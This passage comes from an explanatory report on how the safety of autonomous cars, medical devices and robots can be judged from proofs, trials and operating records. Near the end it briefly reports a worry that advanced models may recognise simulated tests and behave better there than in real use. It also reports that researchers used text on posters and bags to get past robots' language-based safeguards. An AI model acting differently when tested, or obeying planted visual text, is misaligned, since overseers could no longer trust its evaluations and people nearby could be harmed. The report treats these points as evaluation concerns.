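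Shared software also makes it hard to spot a bad release in the pooled record. The faulty school-bus software was in wide use for about nine weeks, while the fleet was driving roughly two million miles a week, or about 18 million miles in total. At Waymo's usual rate, 0.2 serious crashes would be expected over that distance. If the software had also made serious crashes ten times as frequent, two would be expected. The total through June 2026 would then have been about five instead of three, and the published reduction would still have been above 90 percent.

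The same uniformity also makes it faster to correct a fault across the fleet. Once Waymo had a fix for the known school-bus fault, it took 12 days to install it in every car, and nobody could retrain every human driver in a city in that time. But a wrong or incomplete fix reaches every car just as quickly.

### New cities, motorways and snow

Waymo's crash rate applies only to the conditions in which its cars drove, and none of the cities in its data gets much snow. Suppose its cars had 20 times their usual rate of injury crashes on snow, and drove 5 percent of their miles in a new city on snow. Their overall rate there would be 0.95 × 0.67 + 0.05 × 13.4, or about 1.3 per million miles, nearly double the present 0.67. That might still be better than human drivers, who also crash more in snow, but we can't tell from the present record whether the right multiplier is 2, 20 or 200.

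Motorways have higher speeds as well as different hazards. About half of the 64 Waymo crashes in the IIHS study happened on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, and none happened where the limit was above 45 mph. A car at 65 mph has almost seven times the kinetic energy it has at 25 mph. Proving motorway safety from mileage also means starting almost from zero. If a fleet drove five million motorway miles without a serious crash, the rule of three would show only that its serious-crash rate was below 0.6 per million miles. That limit is nearly three times the human rate on the surface streets where Waymo drives.

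The evidence is more encouraging for new cities. Waymo's injury rates are 65 to 90 percent below the benchmark in all five areas with enough data. Carol Flannagan, a road safety researcher at the University of Michigan, says in Waymo (2026) that the consistency across locations strengthens the conclusions. Waymo's results also remained good as the company changed its operations considerably, for example by adding airports. Atlanta is the best test because it is a recent addition to the data and has its own road layout. Waymo had 86 percent fewer injury crashes than the benchmark over its first 5.4 million miles there.

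Five cities are a small sample, and not a random one, since Waymo chose them and they all have mild winters. Even if they were a random sample, the commuter's rule from the railway example would give 95 percent confidence only that Waymo does worse than people in fewer than 45 percent of cities. That bound is too pessimistic, because the rule ignores how large the reductions were. Waymo already serves 15 cities, but in most of them it has driven too little for a comparison.

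### Other companies

The public can calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because mileage for the other operators isn't available. The IIHS study found 89 crashes serious enough to report for Waymo, 50 for Cruise, and 10 for Amazon's Zoox. These counts don't show which company is safest. Zoox may have had fewer crashes because it drove more safely or just because it drove fewer miles.

Tesla began carrying passengers in its robotaxis in Austin in June 2025, at first with an employee on board. According to IIHS, Waymo was still the only company publishing its driverless mileage in July 2026. Figures for the driver-assistance system in Tesla's ordinary cars can't replace the missing robotaxi data, because a human driver supervises that system.

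California publishes test mileage. Companies with test permits drove 4.19 million miles there without a human driver in the year to November 2025, according to the California State Assembly. Even if none of them had a serious crash in that distance, by the rule of three the upper limit on their combined rate of serious crashes would be about 0.7 per million miles, more than three times Waymo's human benchmark.

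Cruise, which belonged to General Motors, shows how much a single event can matter. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car also hit her, stopped, and then dragged her as it tried to pull over. Pulling over is the right response to almost any collision, but it was wrong in this rare case. California withdrew the company's permits, and Cruise ended its driverless service that month.

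### The benefit where the cars already drive

Even with all these faults, those who think the evidence is already good enough can point to how much lower Waymo's crash rate is. If Waymo's true serious-crash rate were at the top of its 95 percent interval, it would have had 8.8 serious crashes over the distance driven. If its benchmark were also twice as high as it should be, human drivers would have had only 29, and Waymo would still have had 70 percent fewer. No plausible correction for empty cars, unreported crashes or location weighting removes an advantage that large. The IIHS researchers, who used the company's mileage but their own method, also found a large reduction.

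Waiting also causes harm. Waymo estimates that, at four million miles a week, its cars prevent one serious crash every eight days. At that rate, if human drivers drove those miles for a year, there would be about 45 more crashes with serious injuries or deaths. Faults like the one with school buses would have to cause a great deal of harm to outweigh that, and so far they have caused no known collisions.

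This is a strong argument for letting the cars continue on the streets where they built the record. It applies only to serious crashes as a whole, because there is too little data on deaths, and it does not support driving on motorways or in snow. A regulator can act on that distinction, as California did in November 2026 when its order took Waymo off the motorways but left its service on city streets running.

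## Judging medical devices that act on the patient

A driverless car can usually stop when it meets something it can't handle, but a pacemaker has to keep working because the patient's next heartbeat may depend on it. An automated insulin pump can pause briefly, but someone with type 1 diabetes who gets no insulin may be dangerously ill within hours. A surgeon can halt a surgical robot, though it may already have cut tissue. Researchers have proved a good deal about pacemaker software and have run large trials of insulin pumps, but they have only laboratory results so far for robots that perform surgery on their own.

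### Pacemaker software and a model of the heart

A dual-chamber pacemaker has one wire in the heart's right atrium, an upper chamber, and another in the right ventricle, a lower chamber. It senses natural beats through these wires and sends an electrical pulse when an expected beat doesn't come. Because this job is almost entirely timing, Jiang, Pajic and colleagues, in *Modeling and Verification of a Dual Chamber Implantable Pacemaker*, described the software with timed automata, which are diagrams of states in which clocks determine when the device moves from one state to the next. They worked from specifications by the manufacturer, Boston Scientific. They then used a model checker, a program that explores every possible run, to search for one that broke a requirement.

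The checker also needs a model of the patient's heart. Jiang and colleagues used a "random heart", in which each chamber may beat at any moment within a chosen interval after its last beat. If that interval runs from zero to infinity, the model includes every sequence of beats a real heart could produce, along with many that are impossible.

| Software | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Basic pacemaker | The ventricle never goes more than 1,000 ms without a beat (60 a minute) | proved |
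| Basic pacemaker | The device never paces the ventricle within 400 ms of its last beat (150 a minute) | proved |
| With mode switch | Never more than 1,000 ms without a beat | violated |
| With mode switch | Never paces within 400 ms | proved |
| With mode switch | The switch always happens when the atria race | violated |
| With loop detection | Both rate limits | proved |
| With loop detection | No endless loop | proved for a simplified version |

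The mode switch is for patients whose atria sometimes race while their ventricles keep a normal rhythm. A basic pacemaker paces the ventricles to follow the atria, so it can speed up the ventricles and make a tolerable condition worse. The mode switch stops this tracking until the atria slow down. While tracking is off, the pacemaker times each ventricular pulse 1,000 ms from the last ventricular beat. When tracking resumes, it times the pulse 150 ms from the last atrial beat. If the atrial beat that triggers the switch back comes 950 ms after the last ventricular beat, the pulse due at 1,000 ms arrives at 1,100 ms. One late pulse would probably do no harm, but the new safety feature broke the 1,000 ms limit that the old software kept.

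The failure to switch has a different cause. To filter out noise, the pacemaker ignores the atrium for 50 ms after each ventricular beat. Suppose the atria beat every 200 ms, which the software should count as fast. If one beat falls in the blind period, the software measures a single interval of 400 ms and counts it as slow. If that happens often enough, the pacemaker never switches.

In some patients, a paced ventricular beat travels backwards to the atrium, where the pacemaker senses it as a new atrial beat and paces again, creating an endless loop at up to 150 beats a minute. When Jiang and colleagues restricted their random heart model to healthy rates, the loop could not occur because the two chambers beat independently. The checker found it only after they added a path between the chambers. The manufacturer's remedy recognises the loop by comparing each delay with an earlier one, but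 the researchers' timed automata could not store past clock values, so they verified a substitute that checks whether the delay lies in a known range.

All these proofs cover one typical combination of settings, although doctors can adjust each timing for the patient. They also apply to a model of the software, which a manufacturer still has to turn into code. In 2007, a software research consortium issued a public challenge to formally verify a pacemaker. *Show, Don't Tell* (2024) mentions a list of 48 papers on pacemaker modelling and verification, and reports that in one effort researchers modelled the entire specification but never proved that their model satisfied it.

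### Why a body is harder to model than a car

A heart model that allows impossible behavior as well as all real behavior can still be used to prove that something never happens. If the pacemaker keeps its rate limits with every heart the model allows, it keeps them with real ones. But when the checker reports a violation, the heart in the counterexample may be impossible. *Towards the Emulation of the Cardiac Conduction System for Pacemaker Testing* (2016) concludes that engineers must check every reported violation against a more concrete heart model. In *Closed-loop Verification of Medical Devices With Model Abstraction and Refinement*, researchers began with a model based on physiology, simplified it in stages, and put detail back by hand whenever a counterexample turned out to be spurious.

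Engineers can measure a car's braking on a track in an afternoon, and the next car off the production line will brake much the same. Patients vary far more than cars, and even a single patient changes between morning and evening. Engineers also cannot push a patient to the point of failure to find the limit.

Safety requirements for drug pumps usually concern the pump itself, which limits what a proof can show. For example, a public set of requirements for hospital painkiller pumps, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) helped to write, includes the rule that the pump gives no extra dose while it is in an alarm state. *A Model-Based Approach to Support Validation of Medical Cyber-Physical Systems* describes a formal check of a model of insulin pump software against three safety requirements. The researchers' original modelling tool did not support formal verification, so they rebuilt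 the model in one that did. The new tool also checks for design errors such as division by zero and logic that can never run.

A proof of that kind can establish that a pump never delivers more than two units of insulin in an hour, but whether two units are safe depends on the wearer. Suppose each unit lowers an adult's glucose by 40 mg/dL and a small child's by 100. Starting from 180, the adult ends up at a healthy 100, while the child would be heading for a severe low, which requires another person's help. The pump can't remove insulin it has already delivered, and that insulin keeps working for hours. To prove that glucose stays in a safe range, an engineer would need limits on the wearer's sensitivity, meals, exercise and illness. If those limits were wide enough to cover everybody, the proof could allow hardly any dose.

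### Simulated patients in place of animals

Developers of insulin systems turned to simulation instead. In 2008 the FDA accepted a simulator from the universities of Virginia and Padova as a substitute for animal trials of insulin control software. It has 300 virtual patients, split equally among adults, adolescents and children. According to *In Silico Clinical Trials in Drug Development*, the simulator's makers drew each patient's characteristics from distributions that describe people with type 1 diabetes, and added the errors of glucose sensors and insulin pumps.

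The simulator runs 24 hours of treatment in under two seconds (*Diabetes Technology*), so simulating a year for all 300 patients takes less than three days. Developers can also test conditions that would be unethical to impose on volunteers. *Closed-loop insulin delivery for treatment of type 1 diabetes* lists sensor dropouts, large calibration errors, failed communication and meals that the wearer forgets to announce.

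But simulating more days does not test the device on more kinds of body. If one adult in 100 has an unusual response to insulin, a random sample of 100 adults has a 37 percent chance of including nobody with that response. Some studies use far fewer adults. *A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter* tested a deep reinforcement learning controller on ten simulated adults and ten simulated children. A random sample of ten adults would miss the unusual response 90 percent of the time.

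The simulator can also contain an error that affects every simulated patient. *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes* explains that the 2008 and 2013 versions left out the daily rhythm of insulin sensitivity, so the same meal produced the same glucose curve at breakfast and at dinner. Until a later version added the rhythm, a controller could pass in simulation without having coped with the early-morning rise in glucose that many patients have. *Diabetes Technology* states that good performance in simulation does not guarantee good performance in people. The FDA accepted the simulator as a reason to begin human trials but still expected those trials to be done.

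### What an insulin trial can and can't detect

Brown, Kovatchev and colleagues ran one of the main trials, *Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes* (2019). They gave 112 people an automated system called Control-IQ and 56 people a pump and sensor without the automation. The automated group's time in the target glucose range rose from 61 to 71 percent, while the other group's stayed at 59 percent. Nobody in either group had severe low blood sugar. One person in the automated group developed ketoacidosis, a dangerous result of too little insulin.

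The benefit was large enough to establish with 168 people, but the evidence on severe lows is much thinner. Following 112 people for half a year gives 56 patient-years. With no severe lows in that time, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about five per 100 patient-years. Lowering the bound to one per 100 would take 300 patient-years without a severe low, or 600 people for six months. Severe lows tend to recur in the same people, so the number needed is higher. Still, a trial of that size is feasible, whereas few developers could drive hundreds of millions of miles before release.

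Rare harms are hard to interpret even when they occur during a trial. The *Multicenter, Randomized Trial of a Bionic Pancreas in Type 1 Diabetes* (2022), a larger trial of another system, compared 219 people who used the device for 13 weeks with 107 who continued their usual care. The device improved average glucose. Severe lows occurred at a rate of 17.7 per 100 patient-years with the device and 10.8 without it. These rates come from only about ten and three events, respectively, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The trial neither shows that the device causes severe lows nor rules out a substantial increase.

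Later use largely confirmed the average benefit of Control-IQ. Among more than 9,000 people who used it in its first year on sale, time in range rose from 64 to 74 percent, almost exactly as in the trial. Later use also exposed a fault outside the control software. In 2024 the manufacturer, Tandem, recalled a version of the pump's iPhone app that kept crashing and restarting, which drained the pump's battery and could shut it down early. By mid-April the FDA had reports of 224 injuries and no deaths. A proof about the dosing algorithm would still have been valid, and a trial with an earlier version of the app could not have found the fault.

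### Surgical robots with a surgeon at the controls

Most commercial surgical robots have no autonomy, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery*. The surgeon sits at a console and the robot's instruments copy the surgeon's hand movements. The long record of these machines is therefore mostly evidence about hardware and surgeons.

In *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery*, Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues (2016) reviewed the robotic surgery reports in the FDA's public database for 2000 to 2013. They found 10,624 adverse events over roughly 1.75 million operations, including 144 deaths, 1,391 injuries and 8,061 malfunctions. Pieces of burnt or broken instruments fell into the patient in 14.7 percent of the reports. Instruments gave off electric arcs in 10.5 percent and moved or switched on unintentionally in 8.6 percent. From 2007, the rate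 of reported injuries and deaths stayed at around 83 per 100,000 operations, although the number of operations grew greatly.

These rates are lower bounds, because hospitals and manufacturers don't report everything. Alemzadeh and colleagues also warn that the reports can't show whether robotic surgery is more or less dangerous than other surgery. Injuries, deaths and switches to another technique were 2.2 times as common per robotic operation in heart, chest, head and neck surgery as in gynaecology and urology. But those operations are more complex, so the robot may not have worked any worse in them.

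### Eight gallbladders

In *SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a group led from Johns Hopkins University used two AI models to have a standard da Vinci surgical robot carry out part of an operation by itself. Every three seconds, one model processes the camera images and produces an instruction in words, such as to grab the gallbladder or move the right arm to the right. The other turns the instruction into about two seconds of movement. Both learned from about 17 hours of recordings of people performing the same steps on pig organs.

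The robot then succeeded on eight out of eight gallbladders it had not seen before, correcting its own errors on the way. *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* explains that the robot performed the 17 steps of clipping and cutting the duct and artery, and paused for people to load clips and change tools. ZME Science overstated this as a full operation "with zero help from humans". The organs had already been removed from the animals, so nothing bled or moved with breathing. In a preliminary comparison, the robot moved more smoothly than an expert surgeon but took about 41 percent longer.

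Eight successes in eight attempts support only a weak claim about reliability. The zero-failure formula gives a 95 percent upper bound of about 31 percent on the failure rate. A robot that fails in 30 percent of operations would have a 6 percent chance of succeeding in all eight attempts.

Counting the steps in the same eight operations separately adds no information about whole operations. With 17 steps per operation, there were 8 × 17 = 136 successful steps. If the steps were independent and equally hard, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 2.2 percent per step. But an operation succeeds only if all 17 steps do, so the upper bound for a whole operation would be 1 − 0.978¹⁷, which is again about 31 percent.

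Lowering the bound on the failure rate to 1 percent would take 299 operations without a failure. Surgeons commonly put the rate of serious bile duct injury in keyhole gallbladder removal at about three per 1,000, and showing that the system matches that rate would take about 1,000 operations without such an injury. Even then, the result would apply only to the conditions of the test. Kim and colleagues call their experiment a milestone towards clinical use, which is fair, because eight organs are enough to show that a learned system can carry out a long sequence of delicate steps and recover from mistakes.

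### The evidence behind FDA clearances

Most AI-enabled medical devices reach the American market through the 510(k) procedure, in which the manufacturer shows that a product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. This procedure does not generally require a trial in patients. Implanted pacemakers go through premarket approval, which is much stricter.

In *The illusion of safety*, Abulibdeh, Celi and Sejdić (2025) argue that the FDA's process gives doctors and patients false confidence. They say that monitoring after approval is inconsistent and want approvals revised when a device's performance declines. Their report is mainly a policy argument. In a follow-up, *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) found that, of the 1,357 devices authorised by December 2025, 34 had a linked registered trial and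 three had been assessed on outcomes such as death, serious illness or quality of life. The search followed links on the FDA's own summary pages, so it would have missed any trial without a link.

Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found that 60 of 950 cleared devices had been recalled, for a total of 182 recalls, and that 43 percent of the recalls came within a year of clearance. The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported clinical validation. This association may not be causal, since companies that skip validation may also be less careful elsewhere. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found a weaker link after adjusting for other differences. For a typical device with no reported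 problems, they estimated the chance of a recall in the first year at 4.9 percent without a clinical study and 3.7 percent with one, with wide margins of error on both.

Most of this evidence concerns software that reads images. Radiology accounts for 78 percent of the 1,357 devices, and only three of the 34 trials concerned treatment. In the recall study by Lee and colleagues, 109 of the 182 recalls were for diagnostic or measurement errors and 14 were for physical hazards. The overall recall rate is therefore not a reliable estimate for insulin pumps or surgical robots.

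Ren and colleagues found that manufacturers had recalled 12.1 percent of devices that combined software with hardware, compared with 2.1 percent of software-only devices. This is the closest finding to devices that act on the patient, though the combined group includes scanners, which only take pictures. Two of the six implanted devices had been recalled, but six devices are too few to estimate a recall rate.

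The concern about missing trials applies even more strongly to devices that act on the patient. A program that reads scans can be tested on stored scans because its answer doesn't change the image, but stored glucose readings can't test an insulin controller this way, since a different dose would have changed the later readings. Testers have to model the patient's response or try the device on patients.

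### Changes approved in advance

A manufacturer that retrains a device's AI model normally needs the FDA's permission again if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A predetermined change control plan lets it get that permission in advance. The plan describes the intended changes, the tests each one must pass, and the expected benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, but anything outside the plan still needs one.

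Congress gave the FDA explicit authority to approve predetermined change control plans in December 2022. The agency published draft guidance on these plans for AI-enabled devices in April 2023 and final guidance in December 2024. The guidance only makes recommendations, but an authorised plan sets the limits of what the manufacturer may change without asking the agency again.

For an insulin system, a plan might allow the maker to retrain the part that detects meals if the new version does at least as well as the old one on a fixed set of recordings and in simulation. This test is quick and can be verified, but it makes the simulator's omissions more important, because some new versions would reach patients without another trial. A plan that allowed only changes within a fixed dose limit would carry less risk than one that let the limit change.

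### The case for trials without a proof

Hardly anyone demands a proof of safety in every patient before approving an insulin pump. Without the pump, patients or their parents calculate the doses, and they make mistakes too, including at night. In the Control-IQ trial, patients using the automated system spent about two and a half more hours a day in the target glucose range. Most failures are also treatable if somebody notices in time. A sensor alarm and a sugary drink will stop many episodes of low blood sugar from becoming severe. Waiting for a proof that covers every patient would mean withholding the pump's benefits indefinitely.

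Supervision is the main argument for surgical robots. People can override or correct the gallbladder robot with verbal commands, according to *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*. A surgeon standing by could also stop it and finish the operation by hand. In 7.3 percent of the events that Alemzadeh and colleagues studied, the team abandoned the robot and finished the operation another way, but those surgeons already had their hands on the controls. Someone watching an autonomous robot has to notice the mistake first, and scissors can close on the wrong duct in less than a second. A cut bile duct is also much harder to correct than low blood sugar. Supervision justifies early trials on steps that a surgeon can interrupt and reverse, but it is a weaker reason to let the robot cut.

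The argument that neither proof nor testing suffices is weakest for pacemakers, because their timing rules are simple enough to verify. Verification matters here, since nobody watches the device from one beat to the next and a patient who faints can't correct it. Software that learns to recognise heart rhythms would be much harder to check, and *Closed‐Loop AI Systems for Arrhythmia Management* points out that too much treatment harms the patient while late treatment can kill. Engineers could still put a proved rate limit between such software and the heart, which would stop the device from pacing too fast but would not show that the software had recognised the rhythm correctly.

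## Judging robots that work near people

A simple limit on speed or distance can protect people who work beside a factory robot, much as a rate limit protects a pacemaker patient. The robot has to slow down or stop before anyone can reach it. Engineers can prove this without analysing the AI model that moves the arm, which makes it one of the clearest successes of deterministic safety. The proof gets much harder once the robot walks or has to touch things in a home.

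### The separation distance

ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), calls the method speed and separation monitoring. Sensors measure the distance between the person and the robot, and a safety controller intervenes if it falls below

S = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r.

*Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency* (Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues, 2021) explains the terms. S_h is how far the person moves while the robot reacts and stops. S_r is how far the robot moves before it starts braking, and S_s is its braking distance. C, the intrusion distance, is how far a part of the body can enter the sensor's field before the sensor detects it. Z_d and Z_r allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

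If nothing measures the person's speed, the standard calculation uses 1.6 m/s, a brisk walk. Suppose the robot moves at 1 m/s, takes 0.1 seconds to react and another 0.4 seconds to stop. In that half second the person covers 0.8 metres. The robot covers 0.1 metres before braking and 0.2 metres while braking. With 0.2 metres for measurement errors and an intrusion distance of zero, the separation distance is 1.3 metres.

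The robot can sometimes slow down instead of stopping, because a slower robot needs less room. The table uses the same reaction time, braking force and measurement errors throughout.

| Robot speed | Separation distance |
|---|---|
| 0.25 m/s | 0.56 m |
| 0.5 m/s | 0.78 m |
| 1 m/s | 1.30 m |
| 2 m/s | 2.64 m |

ISO (2025) has since moved most of the specification into ISO 10218-2, its standard for industrial robot applications. The separation distance is in an annex that anyone claiming compliance must follow.

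The guarantee works because it covers only whether the robot will have stopped by the time a walking person reaches it. It holds however large or unpredictable the AI model is, because the safety controller overrules the model. The sensor doesn't need to recognise people either. If a laser scanner stops the robot for any object, nobody has to define a pedestrian in pixels.

The guarantee still depends on assumptions. Someone who runs at the robot at 3 m/s from 1.3 metres away reaches it after about a third of a second, while it is still moving at 0.4 m/s. If the scanner is at ankle height and misses an arm reaching 0.85 metres in front of the body, C is 0.85 metres and the separation distance rises to 2.15 metres. The electronics can also fail. A safety controller at performance level d, a common requirement for industrial robots, may have up to one dangerous failure per million hours, so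 a small risk remains despite the deterministic guarantee.

People also enter the protected area on purpose. US records of workplace deaths from 1992 to 2017 include 41 workers killed in accidents involving robots. Most of the robots were fixed in place, and many of the victims were doing maintenance. A proof that a robot is safe in normal operation doesn't cover a mechanic who has gone inside the fence and switched off the scanner.

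ISO limits the standard to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, where the people near the robot are working adults. ISO also avoids the term "collaborative robot", because only a complete application can be validated as safe for working alongside people. For example, the same gentle arm might carry a box of tissues or a hot metal bolt.

### Recognising people to save time

An overly conservative robot wastes time by stopping when it doesn't need to. If a driverless cart brings parts to the robot, for example, the scanner treats the cart as a person and the robot stops. Himmelsbach and colleagues proposed shorter separation distances for machines than for people, and used thermal cameras to tell them apart at up to four metres. Mistaking a cart for a person only delays the robot by a few seconds. However, clothing weakens the heat signal, so the system could also mistake a heavily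 dressed person for a cart and apply the shorter distance, which would leave that person less protected.

Bricher and Müller (2025), in *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods*, used neural networks to locate individual body parts. When someone comes near, their robot slows to a speed at which a collision would stay within the force and pressure permitted for that body part. This cut the time for a screwing task by up to 15 percent compared with conventional safety equipment.

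The networks also add delay, and the calculation has to use the worst possible delay. In the example above, another 0.4 seconds of image processing would let the person walk 0.64 metres farther and the robot move 0.4 metres farther, so the separation distance would grow from 1.3 to 2.34 metres. A slow network can therefore lose more time than it saves. Bricher and Müller describe their system as a feasibility study, not a certified safety system. Its safety depends on how often the network fails to detect a hand, which is again a statistical question.

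### Stopping a robot that has to balance

A two-legged humanoid robot falls over when it loses power, whereas a fixed arm's brakes hold it still. *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025), a report by an IEEE study group, gives the average current humanoid's height as 163 centimetres and its weight as 66 kilograms. If it toppled like a rigid pole, its head would hit the floor at almost 7 m/s (25 km/h). It would also reach 1.6 metres from its feet, so it could hit a person standing outside the 1.3 metres in the earlier example, even if that person was safe from the robot while it walked.

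Agility Robotics, an American company, met this problem with its humanoid, Digit. It added an external safety controller to an early version, but this created a new hazard because the robot fell if communication with the controller broke down (Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World*). Digit later got a stop that keeps the motors powered while the robot slows down, then cuts the power (Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations*).

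Agility's newest model, Digit 5, stops or sits down when people come too close. Earlier models had to work behind barriers, and Digit 5 is meant to work without them, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026). Sitting down is a sensible fallback because a seated robot can't topple far, but it takes time. If it took two seconds, a person could walk about 3.4 metres between being detected and the robot being seated, so the robot would need to notice people much earlier than a fixed arm does. Sitting down also requires working motors and balance software, which may be faulty when the robot needs them.

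Digit also uses AI to detect people. NVIDIA, which supplies the computer for this, says that it and Digit's maker will check the AI components against functional-safety standards before an outside body certifies them. So the argument that Digit 5 is safe has to cover the AI, unlike the argument for a fenced arm, which can leave it out.

The operating record doesn't yet provide the missing evidence. Agility's robots have logged more than 65,000 hours at nine customer sites. Even if nobody was seriously hurt in that time, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about one serious injury per 22,000 hours, or one in eleven years of full-time work. Nearly all of those hours presumably came from earlier models working behind barriers, so they are very weak evidence about a robot that shares the floor with people.

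### Standards still being written

Most existing robot standards assume a machine that stays upright without active control. ISO is drafting one, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that need active control to balance, whether they have two legs, four legs or wheels. By mid-2026 it had reached committee draft, which national experts review before a wider vote. Novanta is in the working group, and its *how global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built* dates the start of the work to July 2025 and gives a three-year timeline, which would mean publication around mid-2028.

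Even the finished standard won't cover a humanoid robot in a home. In its summary of the draft, ISO excludes robots outside industrial workplaces and refers makers of household robots to other standards, such as ISO 13482. Part 1 also covers only the robot itself. A second part, on fitting the robot into a particular job, is to follow.

According to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026), China's industry ministry set out a plan in August to have a hundred or more of the most important ones written by 2028. In December it opened consultation on plans for mandatory national standards, including ones for mechanical and electrical safety (周 and 张, *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求*, 2026). One planned standard would require the user's active consent before intimate physical contact. These are proposals to write standards, so manufacturers have no test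 limits to meet yet.

*Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most dealt with physical safety, such as avoiding collisions and handling falls. Fewer dealt with standards or software security.

### Contact and context in the home

A robot that helps an elderly person out of bed has to touch them, so requiring a separation distance is no use. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are founding a research group on the safety of physical AI, point out that almost every task in a home or factory requires contact with something, while existing standards aim to prevent forceful collisions. As a result, most such tasks still take place behind fences.

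For some tasks, engineers can limit how hard a robot presses on a person's shoulder or forearm instead of limiting how close it comes. This prevents crushing, but many household accidents involve hardly any force. A robot that microwaves a metal bowl may start a kitchen fire even if it moves slowly, grips gently and touches nobody, with every measurement of its motion within limits. The same arm movement that politely hands an adult a knife, handle first, is very dangerous if the recipient is a toddler.

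To prove a household robot safe, an engineer would need a list of everything dangerous in a home and a perception system that recognises each item on it. The list is open-ended, and the perception system has the same problems as any camera network, so most of the evidence for household robots has to come from tests.

### What fifty attempts can show

A policy is the AI model that turns camera images and instructions into a robot's movements. Researchers usually test one by having it try a task repeatedly and counting successes, often in only ten or twenty attempts. If it succeeds in nine of ten attempts, the 95 percent confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 56 to nearly 100 percent. With the same success rate over 50 attempts, or 45 successes, the interval narrows to 78 to 97 percent.

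Comparing policies takes more attempts than people tend to expect. If one policy succeeds in 45 of 50 attempts and another in 40, the difference could be due to chance, since two equally good policies would differ by at least that much about one time in five. A laboratory needs about 200 attempts with each policy to reliably tell a true success rate of 90 percent from one of 80 percent.

*A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (TRI LBM Team, 2025) reports one of the most careful comparisons of robot policies so far. The team, at Toyota Research Institute, trained "large behaviour models" on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations covering more than 500 tasks, then tuned them for particular jobs. In 1,800 real-world attempts, 50 for each combination of task, policy and test condition, the team compared these models with policies trained from scratch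 on a single task.

The testers didn't know which policy was controlling the robot. They ran every policy from each starting arrangement of objects, in random order. Before each run, they moved the objects until the camera image matched a reference picture laid over it. These precautions matter because a tester who hopes the new policy will do better may place an apple a little closer to the gripper, and because daylight changes over an afternoon.

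The broadly trained policies did better overall, and their advantage was larger in unfamiliar conditions. In simulation, they were clearly better on 3 of 16 familiar tasks under normal conditions and on 10 of 16 when the researchers changed the conditions. They also needed less data. On the real task of setting a breakfast table, a broadly trained policy tuned on 15 percent of the demonstrations beat a single-task policy that was trained on all of them and never finished setting the table.

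This is good evidence about how to train robots but much weaker evidence about safety, and the team didn't present it as evidence of safety. They made the tasks hard, aiming for success about half the time, so the absolute success rates don't predict how a product would perform.

Success rates also don't measure safety. In 89 of 200 simulated attempts to turn a cup upside down, one broadly trained policy never moved the robot from its starting position. Those attempts failed but were harmless. A robot that set the table correctly but swung a knife past somebody's face would still count as successful. TRI's testers answered yes-or-no questions about each attempt, such as whether the robot dropped the apple, and the same method could record dangerous moments. But even if all 1,800 attempts had come from a single policy and none had been dangerous, the upper bound would be one dangerous attempt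 in 600. A household robot that did 50 small jobs a day would make 600 attempts in 12 days.

For robots that handle objects, He and colleagues quote an acceptable rate of one failure in 10,000 items. Showing with 95 percent confidence that a robot fails less often than this takes about 30,000 attempts without a failure. A warehouse robot that picks 1,000 items an hour can do that in 30 hours. If a person has to spend five minutes resetting a kitchen after each attempt, the same test takes 2,500 hours, more than a year of full-time work, for one task and one version of the software.

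At such low failure rates, disagreement among the people judging the attempts also becomes a problem. TRI had a second group of reviewers check about a quarter of its real-world results, and they disagreed about success in 2.3 percent of cases. In 30,000 attempts, that would be about 700 disputed results, while a robot exactly at the acceptable rate would have three real failures. A fully automatic check, such as weighing the bin, could help detect dropped parcels, but it's hard to think of one for a badly placed knife.

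Testing at several laboratories helps because a policy may suit one laboratory's tables and lighting. In RoboArena, a 2025 project, evaluators at seven institutions chose their own tasks and ran more than 600 blind comparisons between pairs of policies. The resulting ranking depends less on any one room, but it only compares policies with each other, so the top-ranked policy could still be dangerous. It also doesn't give a failure rate, because the evaluators didn't choose tasks in proportion to how often they come up in homes.

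### Benchmarks of household hazards

Other tests directly measure whether a robot's AI model recognizes danger. SafeAgentBench and IS-Bench, for example, put language-model agents in simulated homes and check whether they refuse a dangerous instruction or take precautions while carrying out an ordinary one. ASIMOV-2.0 draws its situations from hospital records of injuries, so its questions are at least based on accidents that have happened.

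A good benchmark score doesn't establish that a robot is safe. Suppose that one household job in 200 involves a hazard and the robot recognises 99 percent of them. At 50 jobs a day, it will miss one about every 400 days. In 10,000 homes, that is 25 missed hazards a day. Most will do no harm, but the benchmark doesn't measure how many will. The one in 200 is also a guess, and the real rate would have to be measured in homes.

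Caution can also make a robot less useful. Alt and colleagues report that on IS-Bench, making a model reason explicitly about safety improved its safety but substantially reduced its ability to do the job. A maker can lower the risk by having the robot refuse more often, until the owner stops using it or turns the precautions off.

Alt and colleagues also expect advanced models to recognise a simulated room as a test, and perhaps to behave better there than in a real one. Their other worry is that robots can be attacked through what they see. In trials with real robots, researchers used text on posters and bags to get past language-based safeguards. A random sample of ordinary homes would contain no such posters, so a low failure rate there doesn't show how a robot would behave when someone puts one up.

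### Filters that override the policy

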